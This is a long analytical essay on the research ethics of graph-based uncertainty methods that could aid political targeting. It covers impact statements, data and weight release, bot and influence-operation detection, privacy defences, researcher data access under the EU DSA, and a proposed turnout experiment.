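*GraphReAct* reprints the current guidelines along with its answers. Under these guidelines, authors should point out a harmful use if there is a "direct path" to it from their work. For example, it is legitimate to point out that better image generators could produce deepfakes for disinformation, but there is no need to mention that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake generators faster.

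GEBM is a good test of this distinction. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2024) describes it as simple and needing little computation. It works on an already trained graph network, without further training, and scores how unfamiliar each node is. It computes three scores, based on the node alone, its immediate neighbours and its wider cluster, and combines them so that a high value on any one raises the overall score. It also adds a penalty for nodes far from the training examples, where graph networks can be confidently wrong. The paper's impact statement mentions more reliable AI and safety-critical uses, but not persuasion.

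GEBM can reasonably be called generic, because it estimates the uncertainty of another model's predictions and works the same way for papers, products or people. To use it for persuasion, a campaign would also need a graph of voters, political labels, a trained network, a message and a way to deliver it.

The case for a direct path to political misuse starts with how people use social graphs. *Generating the Graph Gestalt* illustrates node classification with predicting a user's political affiliation from their friends. Fuchsgruber and colleagues illustrate one of their tests with a new type of user joining a social network. Their method also assumes homophily, which is common in political networks. Anyone with a model that classifies voters could download the code and apply it. Social networks are an obvious use for an uncertainty method on this kind of graph, and such a method has far fewer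 uses than an optimiser, which is useful for almost everything in machine learning.

An uncertainty score can aid targeted political persuasion, but only indirectly. An image generator makes the deceptive picture itself, while an uncertainty score at most helps a campaign decide which predictions to trust and whom to survey. Under the current guideline, Fuchsgruber and colleagues did not have to mention elections. They would have had to if they had tested the method on voters or released a model that predicts party. The guideline is only a minimum, however, and Gasteiger and colleagues chose to mention voting in connection with a method at least as general.

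### Two papers that name targeting

The news-forecasting study by Shivaram and colleagues could be misused much more directly, and its ethics section is correspondingly specific. The researchers call forecasts of a person's news engagement a type of user profiling. They warn that someone could use the forecasts to censor people by ideology, to aim advertisements that widen partisan divisions, or to target people likely to share misinformation. Even a platform that used the forecasts in good faith to limit misinformation, they note, could filter too much.

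For each engagement, the researchers released the news source, its political leaning, the day and an anonymous user number. They withheld the tweets to comply with Twitter's terms of service. They concede that someone could conceivably identify some users from the sequence of news sources each one engaged with.

A rough calculation suggests that it would be easy to identify a person in the file from a few of their posts. Users averaged 39 engagements a quarter, or 0.43 a day. If one outlet accounts for 5% of these, a user has about a 2.2% chance of engaging with it on a given day. If someone knows of three posts in which a person engaged with that outlet, each on a different day, an average of only 0.1 other users out of 10,000 would match all three. Big news days would produce more matches, so the true figure is higher, but knowing a few more posts would make up for that. Because the posts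 were public, someone who found a match would mainly gain a ready-made political history covering several years and posts the person may since have deleted.

*Generating the Graph Gestalt* warns that network analysis could help people identify users through their social links. It argues that its own contribution supports more beneficial uses, because it improves the modelling of a network's overall structure rather than the targeting of individuals. This distinction doesn't hold, because on most of the datasets tested the method also improved the accuracy of node classification, a task the paper illustrates with political affiliation. Still, the practical risk was small, since the main experiments used artificial graphs and proteins.

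### Data, weights and access

Authors first choose what data to test on. If they use only data about papers and products, nobody, including a campaign, learns how well the method works on voters. The Purdue test used real political views, and its weak results were reassuring. Without such tests, warnings about elections are guesses. A firm that sells voter scores will test methods on its own data anyway, so authors usually prevent little by avoiding political data. A better option is to test on people who have agreed to it and publish only the overall accuracy and calibration. Under the NeurIPS code, authors are already expected to get consent from the people in a new dataset or explain why they couldn't.

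Authors also decide how much detail about individuals to release. Withholding all user-level records protects the people in them, but then nobody can check the forecasts or build a better model. Authors can often release less detailed data instead. The best model in the news study used only the number of engagements per quarter in each of seven categories. A file of those counts would have let others reproduce the main result, and it would be much harder than full records to match to a person from a few known posts. Other researchers could not use it to study daily patterns or re-rate the outlets.

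When a model predicts people's political views, publishing its trained weights is riskier than publishing its code. Anyone with the weights can score new people immediately if they have the same kind of data, without first having to find labelled people to train on, as they would with only the code. But withholding the weights makes it harder for outsiders to check the model for errors and bias, and the risk of publishing them fades as parties and opinions change and the weights go out of date.

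These decisions matter more when a model transfers between networks. The system in *GraphReAct* can classify nodes in new graphs without further training, and the paper's impact statement presents the reduced need for labelled data as a benefit. The researchers tested the system on citation and shopping graphs, called the risks limited and marked the question about safeguards as not applicable. Those answers are reasonable for the graphs they tested, but would not be for a version trained to infer people's party affiliation.

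Staged access means releasing a model or dataset to some people before others, or only under conditions. The conference guidelines reprinted in *GraphReAct* allow this. Authors can make a result reproducible by giving access to a hosted model, and can limit access to a closed model to registered users. Reviewers can't reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is the central contribution. Conditions on access deter casual misuse and leave a record of who asked. They are less effective against someone who looks respectable; Cambridge Analytica, for example, got its data through a university researcher. They also exclude people without an institution behind them, and somebody has to handle the requests for years. Waiting takes less work. Authors who finish a political dataset in September of an election year could hold it until December with little harm to science.

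### Would others find the method anyway?

The main argument against withholding a general method is that somebody else will soon publish something similar. GEBM, for example, takes its penalty for unfamiliar nodes from earlier work, and Fuchsgruber and colleagues compared it with about ten other ways of estimating uncertainty, several of which were nearly as good in some tests. If they had kept GEBM private, campaigns would have used one of the others, and hospitals and banks would have lost the benefit of GEBM. Publishing the equations while withholding the code would achieve even less, since a competent programmer can write the code from the paper.

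One weakness of this argument is that every author can make it. If ten groups each publish because the other nine would, the method becomes public even if all ten would prefer that it stayed unpublished. A shared conference rule could in principle solve that problem, although it wouldn't bind companies or researchers who publish elsewhere. Delaying publication can also be useful even if the discovery is inevitable.

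Data and ready-made tools are scarcer than methods. Cambridge Analytica's rivals could download the same free software, but they could not easily obtain the same profiles. An author who publishes a method but withholds political data and model weights is therefore withholding what is hardest to replace. But a method that greatly reduces the need for labels deserves more caution than one that only runs faster, because it makes the scarce data less necessary.

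### Estimating the marginal risk of one paper

Some researchers already argued in their 2020 statements that their work added little marginal risk. Biggs and colleagues, for example, wrote that their method improved existing capabilities but did "not introduce a radical new capability" (quoted in Nanayakkara and colleagues). That may well have been true, but readers can't tell without a comparison.

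The published results for GEBM provide one. Fuchsgruber and colleagues left some classes out of the training data, as Stadler and colleagues had done. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the unfamiliar node got the higher uncertainty. The first column of results uses only the network's ordinary probabilities, which require no extra computation, and the second uses the Graph Posterior Network from 2021.

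| Graph | Network alone | Graph Posterior Network | GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML (papers) | 89.7% | 88.1% | 91.6% |
| Amazon Photo (products) | 74.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% |
| Coauthor-CS (researchers) | 89.7% | 88.3% | 92.8% |

GEBM scored two or three points higher than the better of the two older options on two graphs and nearly four points lower on the third. The gain was much larger when the researchers replaced nodes' features with noise. On CoraML, the figure rose from 59.9% for the network alone to 94.5% with GEBM. GEBM doesn't change the network's percentages, so it doesn't improve their calibration.

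The next step is to convert the improvement into something a campaign cares about. A rough formula is

$$\text{added votes} \approx n \times \frac{s}{c} \times t$$

where $n$ is the number of campaigns that would adopt the method in each election, $s$ is what each would save compared with the best alternative, $c$ is the cost of winning a vote, and $t$ is the number of elections before an equally good method appears anyway.

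Suppose a campaign wants survey answers from 600 people of a kind its model knows little about. If 60% of the people its current method selects are of that kind, it needs 1,000 surveys. A better method that raises the share to 70% reduces the number to 857. At $5 a survey, the campaign saves about $715, enough to win seven votes at the $100 per vote used earlier. If 200 campaigns do this for one election, their savings could win about 1,430 votes in total, divided among opposing sides. If somebody publishes a political dataset that a campaign would otherwise have bought for $500,000, that campaign saves enough to win 5,000 votes, about 700 times as much as it saves with the better method.

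These inputs are guesses, so an author should try a range of values. Arguing that others will find the method anyway amounts to claiming that $t$ is small, so authors who rely on this argument should say how soon they expect others to find it. The number of votes changed is also an imperfect measure of harm, since honest persuasion can be harmless, and a government can do great harm without changing any votes if it uses the same scores to find dissidents.

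An author who has made this estimate can write a useful statement in a few sentences. For GEBM, it could say that the method shows which people in a network a model has little information about, that a campaign could use this to choose whom to survey, that the tests included no voters, and that the method doesn't measure who is persuadable. Such a statement won't stop a determined campaign, but it can help platforms and regulators know which use to look for. It places almost no burden on open science, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harms. Exaggerating the risk does harm too, because an unsupported claim that a method can swing elections gives people another reason to distrust the results.

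## What researchers can build and measure in defence

Uncertainty estimates can help a platform decide which accounts to remove, just as they can help a campaign decide whom to contact. Both have a probability for each account and have to choose whether to act on it.

### Bots and the option not to decide

Detectors of automated accounts usually label every account. Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking Social Bots*, built one that can leave an account undecided. It is a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. For each account it draws 10,000 sets of weights and makes a prediction with each. The average is the probability $p$ that the account is a bot, and the spread measures epistemic uncertainty. The network estimates aleatoric uncertainty separately, and the two combine into a total, $\sigma$. The detector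 labels an account only if

$$|p - 0.5| > 3\sigma$$

An account with a probability of 80% gets a label if $\sigma$ is 8 points, but not if it is 12.

This rule raised accuracy from 92.5% to 96.6% on Twitter accounts that researchers labelled between 2017 and 2019. The table converts the published rates into counts for 1,000 humans and 1,000 bots.

| | Every account labelled | Only sure cases labelled |
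|---|---|---|
| Humans wrongly labelled as bots | 79 | 28 |
| Bots caught | 929 | 795 |
| Accounts left undecided | 0 | 331 |

The computation is modest, at about 8 milliseconds per account on one consumer graphics card, or just over two hours for a million accounts. It is less clear how much the Bayesian part adds, because the method is compared with the same network labelling every account, and an ordinary network could also skip the accounts it scores near 50%.

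Half of the test accounts were bots, which is far more than on most platforms. Suppose 5% of a million accounts are bots and the error rates stay the same. Labelling only the sure cases would catch about 39,800 bots and wrongly label 26,500 humans, so 40% of the labelled accounts would belong to people. The probabilities would also be too high. A score of 90% from a model trained on equal numbers of bots and humans corresponds to 32% when one account in 20 is a bot.

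Unfamiliar accounts are even harder to classify. In *Certainly Bot Or Not?*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on one Twitter dataset and tested them on two others, where they did about as well as chance at ranking bots above humans. Some of the detectors were confident in their predictions anyway. The paper's proposed detector compares an account's profile, posts and ties, and gives less weight to whichever seems unreliable. It couldn't identify the unfamiliar bots either, but it gave them high uncertainty, so a platform would know to check them by hand.

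### The cost of removing the wrong account

The threshold for removing an account follows the same rule as the threshold for sending a tailored leaflet. If removing a person does 19 times as much harm as removing a bot does good, the platform should remove an account only when the probability that it is a bot is above 95%. Suppose the platform removes 1,000 accounts, each with a stated probability of 95%. It expects to remove 950 bots and 50 people, so the harm would equal the good. If the model is overconfident and only 80% of the accounts are bots, the platform removes 800 bots and 200 people, which does 4.75 times as much harm as good.

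Such errors are common in practice. In *The Botization of Science?* (2023), researchers checked accounts that their method had labelled as bots among those sharing mathematics papers. Of the 270 they could assess, 51 were not automated. Those 51 had produced less than 1% of the posts, so acting only on the most active accounts would have spared many people with little loss of effectiveness.

Moderation errors can seriously harm people. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes users whom automated moderation falsely accused of child exploitation. Some lost personal photos or business data. Meta acknowledged some errors but denied a widespread problem. By July 2026, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals, according to The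 Next Web (2026). Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff. If that means 13% fewer per decision, tools that make twice as many decisions as the staff would still make 74% more mistakes than they do.

### How much misinformation people see

Uncertainty estimates can also show whether one country or platform really has more misinformation than another. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) studied posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in March and April 2025. They searched for about 100 keywords in each language, then sampled 500 posts per platform and country, favouring posts with more views. A junior fact-checker labelled every post, and a senior one checked a fifth of them.

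The result could have been different with other posts, labels or keywords. To combine these sources of uncertainty, the researchers drew a new set of keywords, drew new posts from that set, and simulated the corrections a senior fact-checker would have made, repeating the process a million times per language. The percentages are shares of the posts that fact-checkers labelled as misinformation, credible or unverifiable.

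| Language | Sampling error only | All three sources |
|---|---|---|
| French | 17.5% (15.9–19.3) | 19.8% (16.7–23.1) |
| Slovak | 7.6% (6.5–8.8) | 8.9% (5.5–16.3) |
| Polish | 6.0% (5.0–7.2) | 6.6% (4.0–9.2) |
| Spanish | 5.0% (4.0–6.2) | 5.0% (3.2–7.2) |

French stands out either way, but the order of the other three is uncertain. The choice of keywords caused most of the extra width. A regulator who compared Slovakia before and after a new rule could easily mistake a change in keywords for an effect of the rule.

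Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers had keyword records for only three of the six platforms. About half the keywords were ambiguous or related to misinformation, so the searches may have returned more misinformation than an ordinary user sees, and resampling the same keywords can't reveal that bias.

### Finding influence operations

*Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks* (Smith, Kao and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that looks for the accounts behind a coordinated campaign. The researchers collected 29 million tweets from the month before the 2017 French presidential election. The system groups tweets into topics, and analysts pick out suspicious ones. A classifier then scores each participating account by how closely it resembles accounts that Twitter had linked to influence operations. Finally, the system maps who retweets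 whom and estimates each account's impact.

Of the accounts the classifier flagged, 96% were positive examples (its precision), and it found 79% of all positive examples (its recall). Precision depends on how common such accounts are, and known operation accounts alone made up 17.5% of the labelled data. If a fifth of the test accounts were positive, these figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the others. At those rates, among a million accounts with 1,000 real operatives, it would find 790 and wrongly flag about 8,200 others. It is therefore better suited to selecting accounts for investigation than to deciding which to ban.

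The impact of account $j$ is

$$\zeta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(\text{with } j) - Y_i(\text{without } j)\right]$$

where $Y_i$ is the number of tweets that account $i$ posts on the topic, and $N$ is the number of accounts. If 10,000 accounts post 2,000 tweets when $j$ takes part and would have posted 1,500 otherwise, the impact is 0.05 tweets per account. Nobody can observe both cases, so Smith and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the missing one, adjusting for popularity and community to separate influence from homophily. The method found influential accounts that simple activity counts had missed. But the adjustment covers only what the researchers measured, and the outcome is tweets rather than beliefs or votes.

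Platforms can also answer a harmful post instead of removing it. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, tested 36 ways of generating replies to toxic Reddit comments. Some that used the conversation and the user's past comments seemed more persuasive to human raters than generic replies. But as with campaign messages, tailoring did not reliably help, and several other kinds made the replies worse.

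### Adding noise to the graph

People who don't want a model to infer their politics can try to limit or distort the data it uses. Differential privacy does this with random noise. A method $M$ protects individual ties if, for any two graphs $G$ and $G'$ that differ by one tie, and any set of outputs $S$,

$$P(M(G) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(G') \in S)$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means that the output reveals less about whether any particular tie exists. The simplest method for publishing a whole graph has three steps:

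1. For each pair of people, check whether they are friends.
2. Keep the true answer with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, and otherwise reverse it.
3. Publish the altered graph.

In a hypothetical network of 10,000 people, half are on each political side. One woman has 40 friends, 32 of them on her own side. A modeller who knows everyone else's politics guesses that she is on whichever side has more published ties to her.

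| $\varepsilon$ | Real friends still listed | False friends added | Chance the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 40 | 67 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 38 | 472 | 85% |
| 1 | 29 | 2,678 | 60% |

At $\varepsilon = 5$, most of her listed ties are false, but the modeller still almost always guesses her politics correctly. This is because the privacy guarantee covers each tie separately, while her politics show in the pattern of all 40 ties. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise hides her politics fairly well, but 99% of her listed ties are false, so the graph is of little use to anyone.

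Publishing totals requires much less noise than publishing the graph itself. This network has about 200,000 ties if everyone has 40 friends, and adding or removing one tie changes the number that cross party lines by at most one. Random noise with a typical size of 1.4 ties is therefore enough to publish that number at $\varepsilon = 1$. Researchers can apply the same idea when training a graph neural network, by capping how much each neighbour contributes and adding noise to the sum. Those who only need statistics or a trained model have little reason to publish the graph.

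### Hiding ties and changing profiles

A person can also hide ties selectively. The woman with four friends on side A and one on side B had an estimated 93% chance of supporting A if her friends were independent. Hiding two of the friends on side A lowers the estimate to 70%, and hiding three lowers it to 50%, but by then she has hidden most of her friends. For this to work, the ties must also be hidden on her friends' pages.

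Bot detection gives an idea of how much protection this offers. When Wu and colleagues removed all information about ties from their detector, its accuracy on one dataset fell from 92.7% to 86.9%. Calling every account human would have scored 73%, so profiles and posts still provided most of the information. When they added random ties between bots and humans to imitate a disguise, accuracy fell by only about two points, even at the highest level they tested. These were bots rather than voters, but citizens might use the same tricks to hide from a political model, and a detector that works despite a bot's disguise may also work despite theirs.

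Small changes to a profile are less disruptive. A privacy tool could choose them as follows:

1. Train a substitute classifier on public profiles, because the modeller's own classifier is secret.
2. Calculate how much adding or removing each Like would change the prediction.
3. Make the most effective changes that the user accepts, until the predicted probability is near 50%.
4. Check the altered profile against other kinds of classifier.

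Suppose a classifier gives a user an 88% chance of supporting A, which is a log-odds of 2. If the user adds four Likes that each lower the log-odds by 0.5, the prediction falls to 50%. For someone with 170 Likes, as in the study by Kosinski and colleagues, four more is an increase of about 2%. But if the modeller's classifier gives the new Likes half as much weight, the prediction falls only to 73%. A modeller who has collected altered profiles can also retrain on them. The added Likes also worsen the user's recommendations and misrepresent the user to friends.

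None of these measures protects someone whose friends share the data instead, a risk that Bagrow and colleagues measured on Twitter. If the woman with five friends deletes her account but all five upload their contact lists, the modeller can still calculate 93%. Only her friends or the platform can prevent that. The platform could, for example, stop apps from collecting data on users' friends.

### What outside researchers can see in 2026

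Researchers who want to check whether any of this happens in real elections have lost several sources of data. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Researchers still have three main routes to this kind of data.

Advertisement libraries are public archives of advertisements. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms, which at least 10% of the EU population use each month, to keep them (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The libraries don't show which individuals saw an advertisement or how they voted. They also exclude unpaid posts, and contain few new political advertisements from the EU since Google and Meta stopped selling them there. Their quality also varies. The European Commission fined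 X €120 million, partly because its archive was not transparent enough and partly because it denied researchers access to public data, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On*.

Donated data comes from volunteers who record what appears on their screens. Researchers can link the advertisements a person saw to their survey answers and voting records, as in the study of voter suppression advertisements in 2016. But volunteers are not typical users, and browser software does not record what people see in phone apps. Donated data is also least likely to reveal the most narrowly targeted advertisements. If an advertisement reaches one person in 10,000, a panel of 10,000 typical users will contain one recipient on average.

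The DSA also gives researchers a right to data that platforms hold, and for public data they apply to the platform. Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access* explains that, under the Commission's decision, platforms can't use high prices to restrict this access or reject researchers just because they aren't affiliated with an institution. Public data shows who shared or liked a post, but usually not who saw it. Soroush Vosoughi argues in Pasquetto, Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2020), *Tackling misinformation*, that researchers can't measure the reach of misinformation without records of who saw what.

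Those records are not public, so researchers need approval from a national regulator to access them. They must belong to a research institution, study risks to the EU as a whole and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). By mid-September they had approved none, according to a talk by Katrin Weller summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

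In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election was rejected. They applied on the day applications opened and waited almost four months for an answer. The application failed on five of seven criteria, including proof that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator that made the decision. They advise applicants to treat the process as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

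Even a successful application for data gives researchers records rather than an experiment. Platforms constantly run randomised tests of their own features, and researchers have also asked for the data from those tests, but a test designed to improve a news feed is unlikely to compare two models for targeting voters.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could directly measure what a better-calibrated model adds. It would need a truthful, generic reminder to vote and a place with public records of who voted:

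1. Train a standard model and a better-calibrated one on the same data. Each lists the voters for whom it expects a reminder to be worth its cost.
2. Randomly assign every voter to one of two arms, keeping households together so that people don't see a reminder meant for the other arm.
3. In each arm, post reminders to the people on that arm's list. Post avoids the delivery algorithm.
4. After the election, compare turnout among everyone in each arm, including people who got no reminder, and compare the cost.

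The models must be free to choose how many people to contact, because calibration may leave the ranking unchanged.

The number of people needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are turnout in the two arms. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. If turnout is 60.0% in one arm and 60.1% in the other,

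$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.2400 + 0.2398)}{0.001^2} \approx 3.8 \text{ million}$$

The experiment therefore needs about 7.6 million voters, nearly four times as many as the experiment on Acronym's advertising.

Researchers can run a smaller trial by leaving out people whom both models would treat the same way. If 10% of voters are on only one of the two lists, a difference of 0.1 points across a whole arm becomes a difference of 1 point among these voters, and detecting it takes about 37,500 of them in each arm. To find that many, researchers would need to score 750,000 voters before sending any messages.

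A difference of 0.1 percentage points is also optimistic. Suppose a fifth of each arm gets a reminder as effective as Facebook's in 2010, which raised turnout by 0.39 points, and the better model increases that effect by a fifth. Turnout in the two arms would then differ by 0.016 points. The full design would need about 155 million people per arm to detect this, and the smaller one about 1.5 million. An experiment with 7.6 million voters that found no difference would rule out a large benefit from calibration, but not a benefit of 0.016 points.

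### Whether to run it, and what to try first

Even an honest reminder to vote can help one party by raising turnout. If the cheaper design brought out 375 extra voters and 60% of them supported the same party, that party would gain a net 75 votes. Researchers can reduce this risk by avoiding close races and balancing the lists by party. They should not test false messages or messages that discourage voting, even though people fear those uses most.

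Consent is a harder problem because a social graph of millions of voters includes people who never agreed to let anyone infer their politics, even though turnout records are public in many American states. Asking all of them would be impractical, and those who agreed would be a less typical group. In *Tackling misinformation*, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood propose that outside researchers regularly run randomised trials on platforms, with independent ethical and legal specialists deciding which to allow. This would prevent a company from blocking an inconvenient study, but it wouldn't replace the consent of the people studied.

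In the EU, an online version that used predicted political opinions would probably be illegal. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of European data protection regulators, explain that platforms may not use such data to show advertisements based on profiling, even when they have another legal basis for processing the data.

Smaller tests could show whether the full experiment is worth running. Researchers could compare the two lists without contacting any voters. If the lists differ on only 1% of people, and a reminder raises turnout by at most 2 points, the choice of list can't change overall turnout by more than 0.02 points. Researchers could also check the model's calibration with a small survey of people who consent.

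Researchers can also reuse old experiments. If a past study sent letters to randomly chosen voters and recorded who voted, researchers can score its participants with both models and compare the letters' effect on the people each model would have chosen. This requires no new messages, but the estimates are rough. If each group in the old study had 100,000 people and 5% of them were on only the new model's list, the estimated effect for those people would have a standard error of about one percentage point. That is precise enough to detect a very large advantage, but not the differences that a better-calibrated model is likely to make, which are far too small.
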